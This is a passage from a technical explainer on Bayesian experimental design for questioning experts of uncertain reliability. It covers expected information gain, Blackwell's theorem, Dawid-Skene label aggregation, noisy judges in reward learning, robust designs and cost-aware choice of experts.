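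The method is slower than prompting. For one of the larger models, 100 games about animals took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for prompting. But the method does not need many guesses. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, ten guesses were enough to rank five candidate questions in the same order as 85 guesses did.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) does most of the computing once, before any conversation, by training a language model to imitate a Bayesian agent that maximises EIG. The skill did not carry over to tasks left out of the training. *CA-BED* (2026) plans further ahead, using a language model's probabilities to plan questions over several turns of a conversation.

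BED-LLM is good evidence that calculating the EIG works better than asking a language model to judge which question is best. It is weaker evidence about random querying, because none of the versions picked questions at random. All six language models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. The answers came from a program that knew the target and was seldom wrong about plain facts. With a human expert, discarding guesses would be risky, because one wrong answer to a clear question could rule out the correct guess for the rest of the game. Under Bayes' rule, a wrong answer from an inspector with r = 0.8 only divides the odds of the correct guess by four.

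## How the expert's reliability changes the value of an answer

A yes from an inspector with r = 0.8 multiplies the odds by four, whatever the question is about. But how much information the answer carries also depends on the prior. Let p be the prior probability that the true answer is yes, and let h(x) be the entropy of a yes/no variable that is yes with probability x. The inspector can say yes correctly, with probability pr, or wrongly, with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The expected information gain is the entropy of the answer minus the h(r) that would remain if the analyst knew the truth:

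$$\text{EIG} = h\big(pr + (1-p)(1-r)\big) - h(r)$$

| Reliability r | EIG at p = 0.5 | EIG at p = 0.3 | EIG at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.469 |
| 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.618 | 0.298 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.456 | 0.211 |
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.236 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At even odds the formula reduces to 1 − h(r). No yes/no answer of that reliability can be worth more, whatever the prior.

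### Why a few errors cost so much

An expert who is right nine times out of ten provides only about half as much information as one who is always right, because the analyst doesn't know which answers are wrong. If the expert instead declined to answer one question in ten and got all the others right, they would provide an average of 0.9 bits of information per question.

Guessing similarly reduces the value of an answer. An inspector who knows the answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin has a reliability of 0.8. A question at even odds would be worth 0.6 bits on average if this inspector said "I don't know" instead of guessing, but it is worth 0.278 bits if the inspector doesn't say which answers are guesses.

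At the low end of the table, the value of an answer is roughly 2.9 × (r − 0.5)², so doubling the expert's margin over a coin toss makes an answer about four times as valuable. The value grows with the square of the margin because entropy is nearly flat around even odds. An answer with r = 0.6 moves the probability from 50 percent to 60 or 40, which leaves the fact almost as uncertain as before. About 34 such answers, each about a different even-odds fact, add up to one bit.

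The values rise again as reliability falls below 0.5. An expert who is right 20 percent of the time is as useful as one who is right 80 percent of the time, because the analyst can reverse every answer. In the formula, replacing r with 1 − r swaps the chances of a yes and a no, which leaves both entropies unchanged. But the analyst has to know that the expert is usually wrong, because taking the answers at face value would move the probabilities in the wrong direction.

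### Equal reliability on every question

In every row of the table except the last, the even-odds question is worth most and the question at 10 percent is worth least. Reliability changes the values but not the order, because

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2r - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If r is the same for every question, the expert's errors multiply the distance between each predicted answer's probability and one half by 2r − 1, and the term h(r) lowers every score by the same amount. The best question is therefore the one with p closest to one half. An analyst could find it without modelling the expert's errors by using uncertainty sampling, which means asking the question whose answer is most uncertain under the current model. The analyst still needs r to decide how far to trust the answer and whether the question is worth the expert's time.

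In *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise*, Patron, Leiber and Puolamäki (2026) reach this result for sorting items into groups. Their program, BACON, repeatedly asks the expert whether two items belong together. It starts from a prior that favours grouping similar items, and assumes that the expert errs equally often on every pair. This makes the expert's error term the same for all pairs, so BACON asks about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict.

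Patron and colleagues tested BACON on 16 datasets with simulated experts, programs that know the true answer but give a wrong one at a set rate. BACON had the best average rank at every question budget and at error rates of 0, 10 and 20 percent, ahead of the rival methods and a version of itself that asked random questions. The main results table shows each method's agreement with the true grouping after 100 questions, with 10 percent of answers wrong, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Averaging over the datasets, BACON scored 0.42 before any questions, 0.66 after random questions and 0.76 after chosen ones. Random questions therefore produced about 70 percent of the improvement that chosen ones did, and on many datasets the random version also beat the rival methods, which chose their questions.

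Choosing questions had a larger advantage over random querying when there were more groups, averaging about 0.05 on datasets with two or three groups and 0.135 on those with five or more. This may be because, by the formula, a random question is less informative when there are more groups. With two equal groups, a random pair has about even odds of belonging together, so a random question is close to the best one. With ten equal groups, the chance is about one in ten, and at r = 0.9 the value of an answer drops from 0.531 bits to 0.211.

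BACON also estimates the expert's error rate as it goes, and it did about as well as a version given the true rate of 10 percent. The program became overconfident when the assumed rate was 1 percent and learned slowly when it was 30 percent.

Uncertainty sampling and EIG agree exactly only if the expert is equally likely to be wrong when the true answer is yes and when it is no. The overcautious inspector described earlier says yes for 90 percent of contaminated lines and 40 percent of clean ones. Asking this inspector about a line with a 70 percent chance of contamination yields an expected 0.192 bits, while asking about one with a 30 percent chance yields 0.172, even though the two lines are equally uncertain.

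### Questions the expert can answer

When reliability varies between questions, the ranking of questions can change completely. Suppose the inspector is right 60 percent of the time about a fact with even odds and 95 percent of the time about a fact with a prior of 10 percent. Uncertainty sampling would ask about the even-odds fact and get an answer worth 0.029 bits. An answer to the other question is worth 0.298 bits, ten times as much. The two would be worth the same if the inspector were right about the even-odds fact 81 percent of the time.

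Houlsby and colleagues describe how choosing questions by the entropy of the answer can fail in practice. The method was originally used for problems with constant noise, where dropping the error term does no harm. In classification, it can repeatedly select cases on the boundary between two classes, or in regions where the answers are mostly noise.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies the problem in robots that learn what people want by showing them two movements and asking which is better. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, it could ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

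A popular method called volume removal has this flaw. It picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at another question that was only locally best. The EIG of a question with two identical options is zero, because the answer would be just as unpredictable if the robot knew the person's preferences. EIG needs no separate bonus for easy questions because its error term already favours them.

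In simulations of four robot tasks, EIG learned faster than volume removal. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with EIG than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions, which tend to be easy too because two random movements usually differ a lot. Adding an "about equal" option further reduced wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues also tested 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Participants found the EIG questions easier than the volume-removal ones, and in the two tasks where they compared the results, they preferred the behaviour learned from EIG. These human tests did not include random questions.

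All of this requires an estimate of how reliable the expert is on each question, and a poor estimate may be useless. Pourhabib (2026), in *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL*, had to decide which questions database experts should translate into SQL, a query language, as examples for a language model. The score was an information gain with a separate noise level for each question. In the simplest case, a single numerical answer with a normal prior of variance v and normal errors of variance σ², the formula is

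$$\text{EIG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{v}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

so an answer as noisy as the prior is worth half a bit. In Pourhabib's tests the noise weighting made no measurable difference. Spreading the questions over different topics produced the gains, and in most tests random choice within each topic did as well as the full method. The noise levels came from how much a language model's own drafts varied, which may say little about where an expert would go wrong.

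### Answers given as probabilities

An expert who can tell strong evidence from weak gives a more informative answer by also reporting how sure they are. Suppose an inspector is 95 percent sure in half of all cases and 65 percent sure in the other half, and is right at those rates. Their average reliability is 0.8, so a plain yes or no about an even-odds fact provides 0.278 bits. If the inspector also reports their confidence, the answer provides 0.714 bits half the time and 0.066 bits the other half, an average of 0.390. Reporting confidence therefore gives 40 percent more information, even though the inspector knows no more than before.

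Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that any observation, however complicated, can be replaced by the probabilities it would imply for someone who started with equal odds, and that these probabilities are just as good for every decision. For a yes/no fact, one well-judged probability can therefore convey everything relevant in the expert's evidence, while a yes or no answer gives only a rounded version of it.

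The analyst has to know what prior the expert started from, however. Suppose the inspector has seen the records that gave supplier 7 a prior of 30 percent, inspects the line, and reports an 80 percent chance of contamination. This figure already reflects the records, so an analyst with no other evidence should adopt it. An analyst who treats it as a yes from an inspector with r = 0.8 counts the records twice and gets 63 percent.

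Most experts are also overconfident, as the record of seed questions showed. This does less harm if the analyst can measure it. If an inspector's "95 percent" is right 80 percent of the time, the analyst can treat it as 80 percent. Recalibration cannot help if the inspector says "95 percent" about everything, because the number then adds no information to the yes or no answer.

To score a question in advance, the analyst has to predict both the expert's answer and how confident they will be. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), thirteen people each compared 40 pairs of vibrations on a game controller, chose one from each pair, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The program gave confident answers more weight when it updated its model, but it chose each pair using a single fixed noise level because the next rating was not yet available. For the inspector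 above, using a fixed noise level would score the question at 0.278 bits instead of 0.390. The final model predicted 92 percent of choices on further pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without confidence ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings helped.

### When a noisier judge is more informative

People often find it easier to compare two things than to rate one, so an analyst might ask which of two suppliers is riskier. Errors are then likelier when the suppliers are close. A common response model gives the probability of a correct choice as

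$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the size of the gap between the two and β measures how sharply the judge distinguishes them. At β = 0 the judge is guessing, and as β grows the judge stops making mistakes.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) argues that a judge with a lower β can be better to ask. If A is slightly riskier than B, a judge who never errs will always say A, so the analyst will never learn that the gap is small. A less precise judge will sometimes say B, and more often when the gap is small, so the analyst can estimate the gap from how often the judge errs.

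A small example shows when this works. The gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The analyst doesn't know which supplier is riskier in one case and already knows it is A in the other.

| Judge's β | Errors at gap 0.5 | Errors at gap 2 | EIG, direction unknown | EIG, direction known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 40% | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 38% | 12% | 0.258 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 27% | 2% | 0.515 | 0.108 |
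| 4 | 12% | 0.03% | 0.734 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.971 | 0.003 |
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

A more accurate judge is always better if the direction is unknown. Once the direction is known, the perfect judge is useless, and the best of these judges is the one who errs 27 percent of the time on close pairs.

Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern with normally distributed beliefs. Sharp judges were best when the belief was broad or centred on zero, but a judge with β around 1 was best when it was narrow and mostly on one side of zero. They scored judges by expected squared error and by expected log loss. Choosing the judge with the lowest expected log loss is the same as maximising EIG.

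They then simulated a program that learned how much people value cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness in a restaurant. It asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants and chose one of 21 judges, with β between 0 and 4, to answer each question. Over 100 runs, choosing the judge by either score worked better than always asking the sharpest judge, always asking one with β = 1, or picking a judge at random. The program began with sharp judges, to learn which features count for or against a restaurant, and moved to noisier ones later.

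The argument is correct, but it depends on the kind of error. If a judge errs from boredom, equally often on close and distant pairs, we can't learn anything about the size of the gap from the mistakes. An answer then has no value at any level of reliability if we already know which option is better. Barnett and colleagues also assume that every judge's β is known and that all judges share the same tastes. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to judges who also differ in expertise and cost.

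The restaurant test may also overstate the benefit of a noisy judge to an analyst who only wants to know which restaurant is better. A perfect judge's choices depend only on the ratios between the three weights, whereas noisy choices also reveal their overall size. Both scores count doubling all three weights as an error, even though it would not change any recommendation.

### Blackwell's theorem

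The finding seems to conflict with a basic theorem about information. If an inspector is right 90 percent of the time and an analyst reverses one answer in eight, chosen at random, the resulting answers are right 80 percent of the time, just like those of an inspector with r = 0.8. An analyst with the better inspector could therefore always imitate having the worse one, and so can never do worse by consulting the better one.

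Statisticians call this kind of random alteration garbling. It may depend on the answer but not on the truth. Blackwell's theorem, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state it, is that two conditions are equivalent:

1. One source of answers is at least as valuable as another for every prior and every decision, provided the analyst uses each as well as possible.
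2. The other source is a garbling of it.

The example of the two inspectors shows that the second condition implies the first. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for questions with two possible truths, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general version.

For yes/no answers about a yes/no fact, the 1951 paper gives a test that starts from even odds and compares the two posteriors each expert's answers can produce. One expert is at least as good for every decision if their lower posterior is no higher than the other's and their upper posterior is no lower. The original inspector's posteriors are 20 and 80 percent, and the overcautious inspector's are 14 and 69 percent, so neither is better for every purpose. For supplier 7, an analyst who stops any line with more than an 8 percent chance of contamination would want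 the overcautious inspector, whose no lowers the probability to 7 percent, while the original inspector's no leaves it at 10 percent. With a cutoff of 55 percent, the original inspector is more useful, because only that inspector's yes would stop the line.

EIG can be used to compare any two experts, including pairs the theorem cannot rank. Garbling an expert's answers never raises their EIG, but Rauh and colleagues show that one source can provide at least as much information as another for every prior and still be worse for some decision.

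In some problems the theorem is enough to identify the best question, without any score. In one of Blackwell's examples, an analyst knows how common two characteristics are and wants to know whether they are independent or linked to a particular known degree. If 10 percent of production lines are contaminated and 30 percent have old machines, the analyst could check the age of the machines on contaminated or clean lines, or check for contamination on lines with old or new machines. Sampling from the rarest group every time, here the contaminated lines, is best whatever decision depends on the result.

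The noisy judge is consistent with this because its answers are not a garbling of the perfect judge's. When A is known to be riskier, the perfect judge says A whether the gap is large or small. Randomly reversing that answer would produce the same error rate for both gaps, but the noisy judge errs 27 percent of the time when the gap is small and 2 percent when it is large. The perfect judge's answers are a garbling of the noisy judge's, since replacing every noisy answer with "A" reproduces them. The theorem therefore ranks the noisy judge higher for learning the size of the gap.

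The difference is that in the comparison model Houlsby and colleagues use, the noise comes before the comparison, whereas a garbling comes after it. The judge's impression of each option contains a random error, and the judge picks whichever option seems larger. Rauh and colleagues note that adding noise to the output never helps, but that changing the input can make a source better suited to a particular decision. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) points out that the equivalence in Blackwell's theorem no longer holds if the definition of garbling includes changes to the input.

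An analyst who can change the question does better by changing it than by finding a noisier judge. If asked whether A would still be riskier if B's risk were one unit higher, the perfect judge will answer yes if the gap is 2 and no if it is 0.5. This answer gives one bit of information, compared with 0.108 bits from the best noisy judge in the table. Barnett and colleagues drew their pairs at random to isolate the effect of choosing judges, so their program could not choose such a comparison.

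## When reliability is unknown, and whether to ask again or ask someone else

The calculations so far took the expert's reliability as known. In practice the analyst has only an estimate, and an estimate that is too high distorts both the conclusion and the choice of later questions. Suppose a production line has even odds of being contaminated, and an inspector examines it twice and says both times that it is contaminated. If the inspector is right 95 percent of the time on each look, independently, the two answers multiply the odds by 19 × 19 = 361, and the probability of contamination is 0.997. If the inspector is really right only 70 percent of the time, the odds grow only 5.4-fold and the probability is 0.845. An analyst who assumes 95 percent therefore expects to be wrong about such a line once in 362 cases, when the actual error rate is about one in six.

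The analyst now has one more question, and can ask for a third look at this line or ask about a supplier with a 2 percent chance of contamination.

| | If r were 0.95 | With the true r of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after two agreeing answers | 0.997 | 0.845 |
| EIG of a third look at the same line | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| EIG of asking about the 2 percent supplier | 0.072 | 0.010 |

The overconfident analyst treats the first line as settled and asks about a supplier who is almost certainly clean, when a third look would be worth more than six times as much. If the wrong r is the same for every question, it doesn't harm the first choice, because the ranking stays the same. It starts to do harm once the analyst has used it to update.

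Trusting the expert too little wastes questions, because the analyst keeps checking what the expert has already settled. A short trial run might not reveal that the analyst trusts the expert too much. In the clustering tests of Patron and colleagues, assuming too low an error rate could help during the first ten questions and hurt only later. Researchers can study such mismatches with simulated experts whose true reliability they set themselves, like the one in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025).

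### Learning r during the session

An analyst who doesn't know r can treat it as another unknown, with its own prior. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.7. After one answer, the probability that the answer is right is 0.825, the average of the two. After two agreeing answers it is

$$\frac{0.95^2 + 0.7^2}{0.95^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.938$$

Using the average of 0.825 for both answers would give 0.957, which is too high. If the first answer was wrong, the inspector is probably the less reliable kind, and so more likely to be wrong again.

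The same update changes the analyst's opinion of the inspector. Agreement raises the probability that r is 0.95 from 50 to 61 percent. Disagreement would put the line back at even odds, but the analyst would still learn about the inspector, because the probability that r is 0.95 would drop from 50 to 18 percent.

The analyst can estimate the expert's reliability, r, without knowing any correct answers, but only if the answers can conflict with one another or with the prior. If the inspector answers one question about each of twenty unrelated lines, all with even prior odds, the analyst learns nothing about r, because a yes is equally likely at any level of reliability. Clustering offers many chances for conflict. If the expert puts A with B and B with C but separates A from C, at least one answer is wrong.

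BACON, the program of Patron and colleagues, uses such conflicts. For each grouping, it counts the answers that the grouping contradicts. If m of n answers are contradicted, the error rate under that grouping has a Beta(1 + m, 5 + n − m) distribution, cut off at one half. The cutoff prevents the program from treating the expert as usually wrong and reversing every answer. In one session with images of handwritten digits, the simulated expert answered 19 of 100 questions wrongly. The estimated error rate stayed near its starting value of 15 percent for about 30 questions, then moved slowly towards 19 percent. An analyst with only five questions would learn very little about r this way.

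Seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, measure r directly. However, the greedy loop will seldom choose one, because it provides information about the suppliers only by changing how far the analyst should trust the inspector's other answers. If r is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.7 and the inspector has given one answer about an even-odds line, a seed question provides about 0.008 bits about that line, while a question about a supplier at 2 percent provides about 0.028 bits. Most of the benefit of a seed question comes later, because it makes every further answer easier to interpret. The analyst can add r to the unknowns that count towards the score, but a bit about the inspector then counts as much as a bit about contamination. Fixing the number of seed questions in advance is simpler.

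Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied how many seed questions are enough when each person can answer only a limited number of questions. Their rule of thumb, as reported in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), is to use the square root of the number of answers each person provides if the analyst judges people by seed questions alone. That means ten seed questions for 100 answers, and about two for five. If the inspector gets both of two seed questions right, the probability that r is 0.95 and not 0.7 rises only from 50 to 65 percent. Workers also start to recognise seed questions when a small pool is reused.

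### Several people and no answer key

With three or more experts, the analyst can estimate each one's reliability from how often they disagree. Suppose three inspectors make independent errors, and each is equally likely to be wrong about contaminated and clean lines. If inspectors 1 and 2 agree on a share $A_{12}$ of the lines, then

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2r_1 - 1)(2r_2 - 1)$$

The other two pairs give similar equations, making three equations for three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of lines, the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With only two inspectors there is one equation, and the analyst can't tell which is better. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) attaches confidence intervals to estimates made from disagreements, which matters because estimates from a few dozen answers are very uncertain.

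The standard method for the general case is the Dawid-Skene model, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces to a 1979 attempt to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. It gives each person a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true category and answer, so it can represent an overcautious inspector as well as a careless one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this table the person's confusion matrix. Neither the truths nor the tables are known at the start. Ipeirotis (2011) describes the calculation as a loop:

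1. Guess the correct answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rates as if these guesses were correct.
3. Estimate the correct answers again, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the usual version, step 3 produces probabilities instead of definite answers. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items in category k, and $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ is the probability that person m answers j when the truth is k, then

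$$p(y_i = k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

where $y_i$ is the truth about item i and $z_{im}$ is person m's answer. Step 2 then sets $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ to the share of category-k items that person m answered with j, counting each item by its probability of being in category k.

The full table can reveal people whose answers are less informative than a single reliability figure would suggest. Ipeirotis gives the example of a worker who sorted websites into G (suitable for everyone) and X (adult). The worker marked 99.9 percent of the G sites as G, but also 99.2 percent of the X sites. If nine sites in ten were G, this worker would be right 90 percent of the time. But for a site equally likely to be G or X, the worker's answer would provide about 0.003 bits of information, compared with 0.531 bits from someone who is right 90 percent of the time on both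 kinds.

Dawid-Skene still assumes that all questions of the same kind are equally hard for a given person. An extension called GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives each person an ability α and each question an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct answer to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time when β is 1, and 60 percent when β is 0.2. Some evidence suggests that modelling experts requires this extension. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked 20 people about causes and effects in a small medical network, and the strength of their judgements varied a lot both between people and between questions. This is only indirect evidence about reliability, because strong judgements are not always correct.

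### Experts who share a mistake

All these methods assume that, once we know the truth, one person's answer gives no further information about another's. If every inspector learned the same wrong rule, they would agree perfectly, and the equations above would give each of them a reliability of one. Lin and colleagues likewise note that, in crowds generally, averaging cancels errors peculiar to individuals only if the judgements are diverse and independent.

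A small amount of shared error can greatly weaken the evidence from agreeing answers. Suppose five inspectors, each with r = 0.8, all say that a line with even prior odds of contamination is contaminated. If their errors are independent, the odds of contamination are now 4⁵ = 1,024 to one, a probability of 0.999. Now suppose that on 5 percent of lines every inspector is wrong, and on the rest each is independently right 84.2 percent of the time. Each inspector's reliability is still 0.8, but the probability of contamination after five agreeing answers is only 0.889.

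Asking more people does not help here. If ten inspectors all say yes, the probability is 0.773, lower than with five. Ten independent inspectors would seldom all be right, so unanimity makes the shared mistake more likely. The errors of the ice-sheet panel described earlier suggest that this is a realistic worry, since its members tended to miss the same quantities in the same direction. Comparing the experts with one another can't reveal shared errors, but seed questions can if they cover the topics where the trade might be wrong. The analyst can also seek a second opinion from someone with different training, even if that person is somewhat less reliable.

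### Designs that guard against a wrong model

Learning r only corrects the errors that the response model can describe. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) look for designs that hold up when the model is wrong in ways the analyst has not foreseen. They treat the problem as a game in which the analyst chooses a design, and an opponent, "nature", then chooses how the data really arise, to leave the analyst as little information as possible. Nature has to stay within a set distance of the analyst's model, because otherwise it could make the answers independent of the truth, and every design would be worthless.

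The solution has a parameter α between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the analyst trusts the model. The analyst should update with

$$p(\theta \mid z, q) \propto p(\theta)\, p(z \mid q, \theta)^{\alpha}$$

so each answer counts for less than Bayes' rule would normally allow. For the inspector with an assumed r of 0.95, a yes normally multiplies the odds by 19. With α = 0.5 it multiplies them by √19, or about 4.4, and two agreeing answers give a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.997.

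The score for choosing designs changes too. When α is close to 1 it is approximately, in nats,

$$\text{EIG} - \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\text{Var}\left[\ln \frac{p(\theta \mid z, q)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

The second term penalises questions that promise a lot of information on average but may deliver very different amounts depending on the answer.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems in which the model understated how much the data vary. The first was fitting a straight line, and the second was dividing subjects between two groups to estimate each group's success rate. The table gives the typical error of the final estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

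| | Random design | Best design by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, α = 1 (standard method) | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| Straight line, α = 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| Two groups, α = 1 (standard method) | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Two groups, α = 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

In the straight-line problem, choosing the design brought most of the improvement, and discounting the data helped mainly when the designs were random. In the two-group problem, choosing the design with the standard score reduced the error by only 3 percent, but at α = 0.115 the best design had 21 percent less error than a random one. So when the model is wrong, choosing can lose most of its advantage, and a robust method can recover some of it. Neither problem involved human experts.

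Caution slows learning if the inspector really is right 95 percent of the time, because an analyst using α = 0.5 then needs two answers to update as much as one answer warrants. Robust designs can also leave out part of the problem. With 100 subjects to divide between the two groups, the standard method put 41 in the first group, while the robust method with α at 0.147 or below put none there. The robust method's average error was lower than the standard method's for α between 0.022 and 0.147 but higher at 0.011, and in all these cases the analyst would have learned nothing about the first group. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case designs may be too conservative, and that nobody has yet worked out how to adjust α as data come in.

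Another approach is to filter outside advice, discarding any that looks inconsistent with the observations so far. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, added such a filter to a neural network trained to choose experiments with the help of a user's prior beliefs or results from earlier, similar experiments. About 30 percent of the earlier experiments in its training were irrelevant. On four test problems, good advice sped up the early stages, and with bad advice the network did about as well as with none. Most of this robustness came from training on a mixture of good and bad advice, and the filter added some more. The filter has nothing to check advice against before the first observation, so it discards all of it, and even an excellent expert cannot influence the first choice.

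### Asking the same question again

An analyst who doubts an answer may want to ask again. If the second answer is independent of the first, its value follows from the reliability formula, with the first posterior as the new prior. For a fact that starts at even odds:

| Reliability r | First answer, in bits | Second answer to the same question | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
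| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.211 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 96% |

At r = 0.9, a fresh question with even odds is worth two and a half times as much as a repeat. With a less reliable expert the difference is small, because the first answer leaves the fact nearly as uncertain as it was. Repeating also makes sense when the analyst is already nearly sure of the other facts. For example, at r = 0.9, a second answer about the first line is worth 0.211 bits, while a question about a supplier at 2 percent is worth 0.049 bits.

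But people asked the same thing twice often make the same mistake twice. An inspector who mistakes a harmless stain for mould will do so on every visit. If the error is persistent, the second answer is certain to match the first and adds no information. In an intermediate case, the inspector repeats the earlier answer without thinking half the time and otherwise judges afresh with r = 0.9. The second answer then adds 0.079 bits. An analyst who treats these repeats as independent evidence makes the same mistake as at the start of this section, even with the right value of r.

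Patron and colleagues let BACON ask about each pair only once because they consider repeated answers from one person unlikely to be independent. They describe two rival methods: ACC, which handles errors by asking about the same pair several times, and NCOBRAS, which asks check questions whose answers already follow from earlier ones. For example, if the expert has put A with B and B with C, asking about A and C checks those answers without inviting the expert to repeat one from memory.

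To tell independent errors from persistent ones, the analyst needs both repeated questions and seed questions, whose answers are already known. An expert who never changes an answer may be perfectly reliable or persistently wrong, and the analyst needs seed questions to tell which. Suppose seed questions show that r is 0.9. The second answer should then differ from the first 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time if the errors are independent, and never if they are all persistent. Twenty repeated questions without a change would be fairly strong evidence of persistence, since independent errors would produce that result only about 2 percent of the time. The repeats should come late in the session and in different words, because an expert who remembers the first answer may stick to it to stay consistent.

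When errors persist, the analyst should ask someone else. After a yes from an inspector with r = 0.9, a colleague who is right only 70 percent of the time adds 0.044 bits if their errors are independent. That is a small gain, but more than the first inspector can add by repeating the answer.

### Choosing the expert and the question together

If several experts are available, the analyst can score every pair of expert and question. Experts differ in price as well as reliability, so the natural score is information per unit of cost:

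$$(e^*, q^*) = \arg\max_{e,\,q} \frac{\text{EIG}(e, q)}{\text{cost}(e, q)}$$

When a statement is equally likely to be true or false, an inspector who is right 70 percent of the time is better value than one who is right 90 percent of the time only if the first inspector's answer costs less than 22 percent as much.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, built this rule into a complete procedure. Their example is a small group that has to choose between many job candidates. Asking the group itself about every candidate would take too long, so the program questions other employees and uses what they have in common with the decision-makers to predict the group's preferences. At each step it does the following:

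1. Update the model of how people's characteristics relate to what they prefer.
2. For every pair of person and question still available, divide the expected gain in information by the cost.
3. Ask the question with the highest ratio, and subtract its cost from the budget.
4. Remove that question, and any that the remaining budget can't cover.

The loop ends when no affordable questions remain. The available questions range from comparing two options to ranking ten.

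Zhao, Li and colleagues timed 408 online workers as they ranked New York hotels by guest rating, price and location. A full ranking took about 5.3 seconds per hotel, so comparing two took about 11 seconds and ranking ten took 53. Naming only a favourite out of ten took 34 seconds, because the workers still had to read about all ten. Ranking all ten gives far more information for about 19 more seconds.

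They then simulated the whole process with ten options, five decision-makers, 20 other people to question and a budget of 90 cents. Over 400 trials, the program needed 20 or 23.5 percent less money than random questioning to reach a given accuracy, depending on the voting rule used to combine the group's preferences. Three measures of information did about equally well. With one of them, the program almost always asked for a full ranking, so some of the saving may come from picking a good type of question, which an analyst could do without calculating anything during the session. The cost depended only on the type of question, so the experiment did not test the choice between a cheap expert and an expensive one.

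That choice can go wrong if the analyst looks only one step ahead. Suppose 300 dollars remain, a senior inspector with r = 0.9 charges 300 dollars per answer, and junior inspectors with r = 0.7 charge 60. Five junior answers about five different even-odds lines provide 0.594 bits, while one senior answer about one line provides 0.531, so the juniors provide more information per dollar. But if only one uncertain line is left, five independent junior answers about it provide only 0.447 bits in total, and the analyst should hire the senior. The greedy rule would still start with a junior. Zhao, Li and colleagues warn that one-step planning can be arbitrarily worse than planning several steps ahead.

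The reliabilities used in the score are estimates. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) compared ways of selecting workers in a simulation with 31 workers, 1,000 yes/no items and ten seed questions. One method penalised workers whose reliability was still uncertain. It selected slightly fewer workers and gave slightly more accurate results than a method that used the estimates without adjusting for uncertainty.

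### Asking an expert or running a test

Sometimes the analyst can have a line tested directly. For an even-odds line, a laboratory test that is right 99 percent of the time provides 0.919 bits of information, compared with 0.278 from the inspector with r = 0.8, so the test is better value if it costs less than 3.3 times as much.

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this choice in which a program repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown payoffs. An expert who knows the best action works alongside it, and the program can see the expert's payoffs but not the expert's actions. At each step, the program can learn from its own trial or from the expert's payoff, but not both. It picks whichever it expects to provide more information about which action is best.

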